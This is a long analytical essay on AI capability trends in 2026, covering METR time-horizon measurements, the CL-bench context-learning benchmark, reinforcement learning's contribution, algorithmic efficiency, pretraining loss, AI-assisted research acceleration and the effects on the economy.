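Here α reflects the model's overall ability and β reflects how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is t = 2^(α/β). If α is 3.6, β is 0.6 and t is in minutes, the horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. The model succeeds on about 65% of 32-minute tasks and 35% of 128-minute tasks. For an 80% success rate, the horizon shrinks to about 13 minutes.

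METR's first dataset, published in March 2025, showed time horizons doubling about every seven months from 2019. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which works out to roughly tenfold growth a year. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Models also improved on work that is hard to score, but less convincingly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were worse than people at judging philosophical arguments and that METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new evaluations useful.

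Individual horizons are much less certain than the trend. When METR expanded the older set of tasks in January 2026, it had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the record horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March considered this much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours was close to the original prediction, although it comes from a different set of tasks.

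Measuring longer horizons is also expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 specialist hours and easily cost over $1 million, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. If horizons do grow tenfold a year, a test that is hard enough today may become too easy before it has been used enough to justify the effort of making it.

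Two reanalyses support the trend but show faults in the measurements. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and for people who failed the tasks. These adjustments changed the doubling time by no more than 10%, but including the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people.

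Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned METR's assumption that task difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They let the data determine the shape of the curve and found that difficulty barely rises for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes. A jump in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. Their curve predicted held-out results better than METR's. The flat stretch can't explain the recent growth in horizons, which is mostly above 30 minutes.

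Training on similar tasks could raise a model's horizon without making it more useful. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered the range of lengths that mattered most for leading models at the time. Training on machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks could help a model solve one or two more of these, which would noticeably raise its horizon. METR's newer tasks reduce this problem, but developers can still use any public description of a test to decide what to train on.

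A bigger doubt concerns work that is less neatly specified. METR rated its original tasks for "messiness", meaning features that make real work harder. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that no model tested at the time scored above 30% on the messier half. METR found that models were improving at a similar rate on both halves, so messiness seemed to lower performance more than it slowed progress.

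*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that METR's measure gives much longer time horizons than AI companies' internal research tasks do. Naam extrapolated METR's measure from a general index of ability and got a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for September 2026. That is 133 times the roughly 12 minutes implied by OpenAI's tasks and 177 times the roughly 9 minutes implied by Google's. METR didn't make this extrapolation, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. Those problems could shrink the gap a lot, though probably not by a factor of 100.

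### CL-bench, a test from Yao's own team

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which Yao co-authored, is a good test of his argument because his team at Tencent built the benchmark to expose a weakness in the recipe. Experts wrote its 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks, which require knowledge absent from pretraining. A context might be the law of a fictional country, a programming language nobody has seen before or a newly released manual. Without the contexts, a model solved less than 1% of the tasks.

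In one task, a user asks for an urgent drone delivery of hazardous goods and demands the use of force_launch_override, a function that isn't in the manual. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use it, but its alternative left out the mandatory airspace request and didn't specify the drone or the destination. The response failed because it met only two of the four scoring items.

Ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The newer GPT-5.2 solved only 18.1%, partly because it broke constraints stated in the material. More reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score by only 2.5 points. Models did best when they had to find and apply written regulations, and worst when they had to discover a law from data or work inside a simulated environment.

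These scores understate the quality of the answers because a model must satisfy every scoring item in a task, and a task has 16.6 items on average. A model that satisfied each item independently 90% of the time would solve only 0.9^16.6, or about 17%, of tasks. Real mistakes aren't independent, however. On a CL-bench test listed in Wizwand's *Agentic Long-context Reasoning on CL-bench (test)*, GPT-5-mini met 54.5% of the items and solved 14% of the tasks, so its answers were far from perfect.

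Published scores since February have risen very little, but they cover few of the strongest models. In June 2026, LLM Stats' *CL-bench* listed only one model, MiniMax M3, with a score of 20.5%. That is not enough to infer that GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.2 still fails four tasks in five.

The reported gains come from software around the model. In the GPT-5-mini test, a method called PEEK raised the share of solved tasks from 14% to 26%. All the scores in that comparison are even percentages, which would fit a sample of only 50 tasks, and the gain would then be six tasks. Another method, ContextGuard, raised a small Qwen model's score from 10.4% to 15.8%, according to Wizwand's *Context Learning Task-Solving on CL-Bench*. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tested twelve existing methods and found that they added little to giving the model the whole context. It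 also traced 95.5% of the requirements for a good answer to the task or context, mostly to explicit statements, so the models had the information but failed to use it.

Everyday material is at least as difficult. *CL-bench Life* (2026), a companion benchmark from April, has 405 tasks based on things like group chats, scattered notes and fitness logs. One chat concerns a book club dinner whose date and venue keep changing, and the model has to work out the final plan and who is coming. Models averaged 13.8%, and the best, GPT-5.4, scored 19.3%. Models often confused the people in group chats. Longer contexts weren't consistently harder, so a bigger memory probably won't solve this by itself.

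These results qualify Yao's third premise. A model can improve at mathematics and programming without improving equally at using a document it has just read. Dou and colleagues don't conclude that the recipe has failed. Their first suggestion is to train models on material that contains unfamiliar knowledge, along with tasks that require it, and their second is to arrange that material from easy to hard. This follows the loop Yao proposed, in which a new test exposes a weakness and developers first try to fix it with new training data. If that works, progress on CL-bench will have depended more on new training tasks than on a new method. CL-bench still wouldn't test the lasting kind of learning that Patel wants, because it gives the model everything it needs in one session.

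### Whether RL adds abilities

Progress sped up around the time RL became a major part of training. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared trends on four measures of ability and found that three had accelerated. On those three, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth, based on unusual machine-learning problems that allow only five submissions and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The three measures that accelerated mostly concern mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers. In the same months, developers also began giving models more time to think, so the timing alone can't show how much RL contributed.

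The Tsinghua paper that Patel raised with Douglas tested RL's contribution more directly. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RL using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Before RL, a hypothetical model solves one problem 5% of the time and another 2% of the time. After RL, it solves the first 60% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 3.5% to 30%. With 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the first.

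Yue and colleagues found that in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the original models often overtook the RL-trained ones when both had many attempts. They concluded that RL had sharpened the models' existing abilities and sometimes narrowed the range of those abilities, while imitating a stronger model's reasoning could extend that range.

One objection is that giving models many attempts rewards luck. Answers in AIME, a widely used mathematics contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses have a 63% chance of including the right one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted an answer only if the reasoning was also correct. By that measure, RL-trained models kept their advantage on AIME even with 1,024 attempts. However, the reasoning was judged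 by another language model, which could make mistakes.

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) supports Douglas's objection that the models in the Tsinghua paper received too little RL. A small model trained for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles learned to solve some puzzles that the original model had failed to solve in every attempt. The largest gains came where the original model was weakest.

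RL can also teach a model to combine skills it already has. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model invented operations on strings of letters, then used RL to teach it to apply two in succession. It could then handle longer chains that it hadn't practised. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) found in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* that RL extended a model's abilities only when the tasks were near the limit of what it could already do. Environment builders try to place their tasks in this same range.

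The distinction between sharpening existing abilities and adding new ones matters less for long tasks. Suppose a job has 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will finish the job about once in a million attempts. If its reliability rises to 95% per step, it will finish about 36% of the time. The model could already do every step, but it was too unreliable to do the whole job. RL could therefore produce much of the growth in time horizons even if Yue and colleagues were right about short problems. It would still depend on pretraining for the ability to do each step, as Yao's emphasis on priors implies.

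### The rising cost of RL

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that even if RL works, developers will soon struggle to afford more of it. He examined charts that OpenAI had published for its reasoning models. Raising a mathematics score from 20% to 80% by letting the model think longer took about 100 times as much computing power per question. Ord estimated that achieving the same gain by extending RL would take about 10,000 times as much computing power for RL training.

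Early increases in RL compute barely raised total training compute because RL started so small. Suppose pretraining uses 100 units of compute. Raising RL tenfold from 1 unit to 10 increases the total only from 101 to 110. The next tenfold increase takes the total to 200, and the one after that to 1,100. Ord thought leading developers had nearly reached the end of the increases that barely raise the total by October 2025.

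Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons now 10x/year* similarly predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL took a sizable share of computing budgets. METR's November update shows no such slowdown yet. This counts against the forecast more than against Ord's arithmetic, which describes the cost of doing more of the same kind of RL. Developers may have found more efficient algorithms or better tasks, or they may have spent more money. They publish too little about their training runs for outsiders to tell which.

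### Open problems in mathematics

The mathematics results of late 2026 are the best evidence of what the models can do, because nobody could have leaked the answers. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

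Computers can check many of these results. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) found that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. Later in October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a problem for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. Five outside experts accepted the proof, but *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) objected that it didn't properly credit the human work it rests on. In November a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open question in mathematics.

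These achievements make it hard to argue that models only repeat solutions they have seen. They support Yao's first premise less directly, because mathematics is unusually easy to grade and success there may not carry over to other work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that the general model with the record score on Epoch AI's mathematics index scored lower than Claude Fable 5.1 on its software index.

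The proofs also don't show how OpenAI trained the model that wrote the October manuscripts. The single prompts suggest that nobody designed a separate strategy for each problem, but one prompt can start a long search by many copies of a model. The same 722 manuscripts could have come from the 2025 recipe with more computing power and better tasks, or from a training method OpenAI hasn't described.

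## How much recent progress came from new training methods

Yao's second premise is that the recipe makes most methods for a single task redundant. This doesn't settle how much the recipe itself still depends on new methods, such as a better network design or RL algorithm. Developers keep most of the figures that would help answer this secret, but OpenAI and Anthropic published some in November and December 2026.

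### Effective compute

Developers measure the computing power used to train a model in operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. A better method can reach the same ability with fewer operations. To account for both the operations and the method, researchers define effective compute as computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If this year's methods need a sixth as many operations as last year's for the same result, efficiency has risen sixfold.

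Because the two factors multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is on a logarithmic scale. If computing power grows by a factor C in a year and efficiency by a factor A, efficiency accounts for

ln A / (ln C + ln A)

of the growth. You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The usual estimate for efficiency, which comes from a study described below, is sixfold a year, with a plausible range from no gain at all to fiftyfold.

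| Growth in computing power | Growth in efficiency | Growth in effective compute | Share due to efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 6× | 24× | 56% |
| 3× | 6× | 18× | 62% |
| 2× | 6× | 12× | 72% |
| 4× | 1× | 4× | 0% |
| 4× | 50× | 200× | 74% |

On the central figures, efficiency contributes somewhat more than computing power, but the last two rows are consistent with almost any answer. Spending is also an imperfect measure of C, because it covers experiments and serving customers as well as the training run that produces a model.

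The computing power used to train individual models has probably grown more slowly than spending, at least at Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that outsiders have usually guessed too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a later clarification that the total includes RL. A reply there points out that the very largest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

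Anthropic has an interest in looking efficient, but the disclosure also helps its competitors, and the company used it to argue for stricter rules. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wants regulation to begin at 10²⁵ operations, which he expects would cover more of Anthropic's own models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This fits his other claim, because researchers need a lot of computing power to find which changes make training more efficient.

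### Where the sixfold estimate comes from

The sixfold figure is from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Their first problem was that benchmarks saturate too quickly for anyone to compare a 2023 model with a 2025 model on the same test. They solved it by placing models and benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Each model has a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and the predicted score is

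σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100% and passes through 50% when C equals D. On this scale GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-4o would score about 33% and GPT-5 about 88%. Epoch AI uses the same method, with different units, for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

The second step separates computing power from everything else. Ho and colleagues assume that capability follows

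C = k ln F + b,

where F is the number of training operations, k is the benefit of using more of them, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k they needed models that differed in size but not in method, and they had enough data on only three families, all from Meta: Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing power needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

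Leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year in total. A gain of roughly 0.3 at constant computing power is a little over half of that, which agrees with the first row of the table.

The value of k is the weak point. The estimated annual gain is fourfold using Llama 2 alone and twentyfold using Llama 3.1, and Ho and colleagues can't explain the difference. Including statistical uncertainty widens the range to between 1 and 50. They also lacked the data to test their assumption that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computing power in small and huge training runs.

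### An old invention that gains value with scale

That assumption is probably wrong. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions that made language models an estimated 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed later improvements from a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much more computing power it then needed to predict text equally well. Most of the improvements reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7, but the combined gain was only 7.9 because some of the improvements overlapped. Even with generous allowances for better data and other changes they didn't test, the total was below 100.

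Gundlach and colleagues found the missing gains when they varied the scale of training. Before the Transformer, many language models used a design called the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing power in small training runs and about a twenty-ninth in larger ones. Extending the trend to the amounts of computing power used in 2023, they calculate that even an early Transformer would be 352 times as efficient as an LSTM. Developers had also been building models that were too big for the amount of text they trained on. Correcting this balance in 2022 also helped more at larger scale, eventually reducing the computing power needed by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the gains that the study could reconstruct.

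This extrapolates very far beyond the experiments, whose largest network had 29 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as the Olmo 3 model described earlier. Finding better settings for large LSTMs would shrink the gap. Also, 22,000 is 6.5 times the reconstructed total of 3,360.

If the general pattern holds, a developer could appear to make "algorithmic progress" without inventing anything, just by training the same kind of Transformer every year with a growing budget, because the Transformer's lead over the LSTM grows with the budget. In Gundlach and colleagues' example, a series of modern Transformers improves by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, but doesn't improve at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer, over which it has a constant twofold advantage.

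This result can be used both for and against Yao's argument. A high measured rate of algorithmic progress doesn't prove that researchers are still finding important new methods, since some of it may come from the growing benefits of a 2017 invention. But it also suggests that rare inventions matter far more than small refinements. Sutskever and LeCun, who think the field needs another such invention, could cite this. The study stops in 2023, though, before RL became a major part of training.

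### What the companies' loss curves add

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published measurements of how well the company's models predict text before any reinforcement learning. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. He therefore wants companies to track that predictor directly and use it in shared safety limits.

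The measure is called log-perplexity, or pretraining loss. It is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each correct next token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A lower loss is better. If a model gives three successive correct tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, the three values are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is 0.77.

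overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 means that the typical probability of the correct token (the geometric mean) rose from about 40% to about 47%.

Most of this improvement is very recent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. At the earlier rate, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's loss has also kept falling, with a marked drop for an unreleased model from November.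 The two companies measure loss differently, so only the slopes of their curves can be compared.

The loss does not reflect the second stage of training, which Kaplan considers a serious drawback if companies were to base a limit on it. But it is useful for dividing up the credit, because it separates gains in pretraining from gains in RL. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some of the figures from Kaplan's post, with scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

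| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than all three but scores 12 points below o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, also had nearly the same loss, while their index rose from 130 to 140.

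The difference between GPT-4o and o3 must therefore come mainly from RL and the longer thinking that RL made useful. The two models are 18 points apart on Epoch AI's own index, which is three years of progress at the rate of the best non-reasoning models.

Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, so nearly all the progress in those years came from post-training and reasoning. From GPT-5.3 onward, pretraining improved quickly again. Yao published his essay in the middle of the earlier period, when it was reasonable to think that pretraining had become routine and that progress would come from applying a finished recipe to new tasks.

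The drop in 2026 counts against that view. RL environments and their graders can't lower the pretraining loss directly, although a model trained with RL might help to select or write better text for the next model. The direct causes must be more computing power, better text or better methods. OpenAI hasn't said how much each contributed. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training operations on the horizontal axis, which would at least separate the effect of computing power from the effects of better text and methods.

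The curve's shape may be misleading. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code, so adding more code to the training text might lower the loss without improving a model's knowledge of history or law. OpenAI admits that the sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the sudden bend is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI began splitting text into tokens differently with GPT-4o. That 2024 change could distort the early part of the curve but could hardly have caused the fall in 2026. The rapid progress in mathematics during the same months also suggests that the improvement was real.

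### Separating methods from tasks

None of these figures is enough to settle the disagreement between Yao and his critics, because each combines several kinds of improvement. Researchers measure how much models improved, subtract the part that computing power explains, and call the rest algorithmic progress. If a developer buys better environments and trains on them with the same computing power, scores rise and this remainder grows. It also grows if the developer removes duplicate web pages, invents a new network design, fixes a fault in its RL program, or lets the finished model think for longer. A sixfold gain could be a threefold gain from data and a twofold gain from methods, or the reverse.

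Some of the progress may come from preparing for the tests. Nathan Lambert wrote in *State of play of AI progress* (Interconnects, 2025) that AI companies commonly make new training data that closely resembles popular evaluations. Companies don't train on the actual test questions, but they pay up to millions of dollars for data that is practically identical. A study that measures capability with those benchmarks will count the resulting gains as better algorithms.

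Lambert considers work on data the foundation of algorithmic progress. He says developers had been using the same loss functions for years and improved their models quickly by training them on the outputs of stronger ones. In one project, a small set of artificial instruction-following examples also made a model better at mathematics and reasoning. He called this a lucky find. It fits neither side of the debate very well, because no one had invented a training method or designed a task to measure or teach mathematics.

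The evidence on how much pretraining data matters is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on it, but they cite a large comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, while the best new one had a claimed tenfold gain. They also cite a September 2026 essay by Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han titled *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*.

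A better approach is to hold one ingredient fixed and vary the other. DeepSeek's models provide an informal example, since R1 started from the same pretrained network as DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI puts V3 at 133 and R1, which came out less than a month later, at almost 140. DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO, an RL algorithm it had published nearly a year before, on a very large number of problems that a computer could check, and the model learned to think for longer. Neither better pretraining nor a new algorithm can explain the difference in scores. This supports Yao's view that the algorithm may be the least important part of RL, and the claim that tasks are the main training input.

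Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) did the opposite in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They kept mostly to one set of mathematics problems and varied the RL method, spending more than 400,000 processor-hours. They found that a model's success rate R on problems held back for testing follows an S-shaped curve as RL compute C increases:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

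Here R₀ is the starting rate and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. M is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A new method can change the ceiling or only how fast training approaches it. Suppose three methods all start at 20% and have a B of 1. The fast method has an M of 1,000 processor-hours, and the two slow ones have an M of 3,000.

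| Processor-hours | Fast, ceiling 60% | Slow, ceiling 60% | Slow, ceiling 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40.0% | 30.0% | 32.5% |
| 9,000 | 56.0% | 50.0% | 57.5% |
| 100,000 | 59.6% | 58.8% | 68.5% |

A team that stopped after 1,000 hours would choose the first method. With 100,000 hours, speed hardly matters and the ceiling decides the result.

In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, many of the details that researchers argue about, such as how to average the loss or normalise the scores within a group, mostly affected how fast the model improved. Other choices, including the loss function and the size of the model, raised the ceiling on its performance. Calculating the network's final layer with greater numerical precision produced one of the largest gains, raising the ceiling from 52% to 61%. The researchers then combined the best choices and correctly predicted the outcome of a 100,000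 GPU-hour run from its early part.

These results qualify Yao's remark that the algorithm may be trivial. On a fixed set of tasks, the training method can determine how much a model eventually learns, and a developer who added more problems might never discover that a rounding error was limiting the model. But none of the listed changes resembles a new way of learning. The gains came from careful engineering of existing methods, in one subject where answers are easy to check.

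Even a perfect experiment might not give a single figure for how much progress came from new training methods. For example, a model could score 40% with an old method and old tasks, 46% with a new method alone, 48% with new tasks alone, and 60% with both. The method adds 6 points by itself and the tasks add 8, but together they add 20. The remaining 6 points come from the combination, much as AlexNet's victory came from both the network and ImageNet. If harder tasks help only a model with a good enough training method, the gains can't be divided exactly between the two.

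### When AI finds the improvements

Developers can now use AI to look for better methods, so methods could contribute more to models' abilities even as people do less of the work of finding them. The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From August to October, METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time workers were at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

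METR estimated that Anthropic's capability index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

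If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, it would account for about 38% of current progress, not 80%. With an old pace of 1 and a new pace of 1.9, the acceleration is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, or about 38% of 1.9. Bot Mutiny reports that METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, which would make AI's share 18% or 53%.

The public evidence for these numbers is fairly thin. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that other reasonable ways to analyse the benchmarks give speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the main estimate to 1.4. Either Anthropic's older models were better than their scores suggest, or the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also concedes that someone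 who looked only at public models, not unreleased ones, could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in pace.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR had seen separate data on pretraining, on RL and on the computing power devoted to each. An outsider would need those figures to work out how much each contributed to recent progress, so Anthropic may have a much better answer than anyone can publish. That answer may still not be clear-cut, since METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

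If METR is roughly right, new methods still matter. Something other than extra computing power is improving Anthropic's models faster than before, and McCandlish attributes many recent gains to better algorithms. He expects progress to speed up further as AI does more of the research, even if training runs hardly grow. Pachocki thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. Both men work for companies that benefit when people believe this, but both published their data to argue for limits on development.

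Pretraining loss is the kind of clear measure that Patel expects AI researchers to exploit. In 2025 Lambert thought rapid trial and error on such measures would make models a bit better but wouldn't produce the kind of idea that led someone to train GPT-3. He also expected traditional pretraining to reach its limits, which the loss curves of 2026 contradict. His first prediction may still be right, because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether refinements or new ideas lowered the loss.

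Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest two obstacles for an automated researcher. First, separate refinements overlap, so the combined gain from a hundred small discoveries will be less than the product of their individual gains. Second, a method as important as the Transformer may look unremarkable in a small experiment, or even worse than the method it should replace, because its advantage appears only at scale. Finding the next such method may therefore take large, expensive trials, whether a person or an AI proposes it.

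## Why test scores have risen faster than economic output

Better tasks, better methods and more computing power have raised test scores. Yao's fourth premise is that these gains have done little for the economy, and his fifth is that unrealistic evaluation setups are the reason. The fourth premise was easier to defend in April 2025 than it is now, because AI has begun to contribute visibly to US growth. The clearest part of that contribution, however, comes from building AI rather than using it.

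### What the economic figures can show

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, or about 1.1% over the quarter. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Axios, 2026) links consumer spending and business investment in AI to the government's latest upward revision. Building a data centre adds to GDP, minus the value of any imported chips, whether or not anyone later does useful work with it. The growth figure is therefore good evidence that companies are spending on AI, but it shows little about whether AI makes other work more productive.

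Output per hour of work is a closer measure. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported growth of 2.1% from a year before, at the low end of the range for the past two years and close to the average since 1947. But nobody knows what the figure would have been without AI, and a real benefit could easily go unnoticed. If AI halved the time needed for tasks that take up 4% of all working hours, it would save 2% of hours. Over two years, that would add about one percentage point a year to productivity growth, which an economist could mistake for an ordinary period of strong growth.

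AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than the economy. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' revenue, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year early in 2026. Customers presumably expect the products to be worth what they pay, and Todd thinks competition from open models tends to keep prices below the products' real value. But some of the money pays for trials that lead nowhere, and the sums are still small relative to the economy, since even $100 billion a year would be about 0.3% of US GDP.

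*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed about 700,000 workers at 718 companies from January 2021 to March 2026, using data from their coding, project-tracking and calendar software. It compared changes at companies that had adopted AI coding tools with changes at companies that hadn't yet, assuming that both groups would otherwise have followed similar paths. Coding agents raised the number of lines of code written by 30% and the number of code changes submitted for review by 23%. The number of finished pieces of work rose only slightly, possibly by chance, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%.

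The extra code piled up at review. Reviews took longer and contained more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. If a team can review 105 changes a week and agents raise its submissions from 100 to 123, finished work rises by only 5% and the queue grows by 18 changes every week. O'Reilly reports figures from CircleCI, which sells software for building and testing code, that are consistent with this. Activity across 28 million automated workflows rose 59%, while the median team's activity on its main branch, the shared version of its code, fell 7%.

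Counting code can therefore make AI look more useful than it is. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, warns that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Kwa still concludes from standard economic models that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. The extra revisions that Chen and Stratton found elsewhere are a reason to doubt that the new code is as good, though their data end before the strongest current models appeared.

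### The case for slow adoption

Three things could explain the gap between test scores and economic output. Yao blames tests that leave out conversation and memory, which leads developers to neglect both. Sutskever and Patel blame missing abilities, such as learning on the job. The third explanation is that models are already useful, but turning an ability into a dependable product and reorganising work around it takes years.

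Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the fullest version of this last explanation in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which is hardly a low estimate. They separate four stages:

1. Researchers invent a method, such as a new way to train language models.
2. Companies turn the method into products.
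3. People decide to use the products and learn how.
4. Organisations, laws and habits change until the whole economy benefits, which economists call diffusion.

Each stage moves at its own speed. Benchmarks mostly measure the first stage, while productivity depends heavily on the fourth, so a long delay between gains in test scores and gains in productivity would be normal even if every benchmark were perfect.

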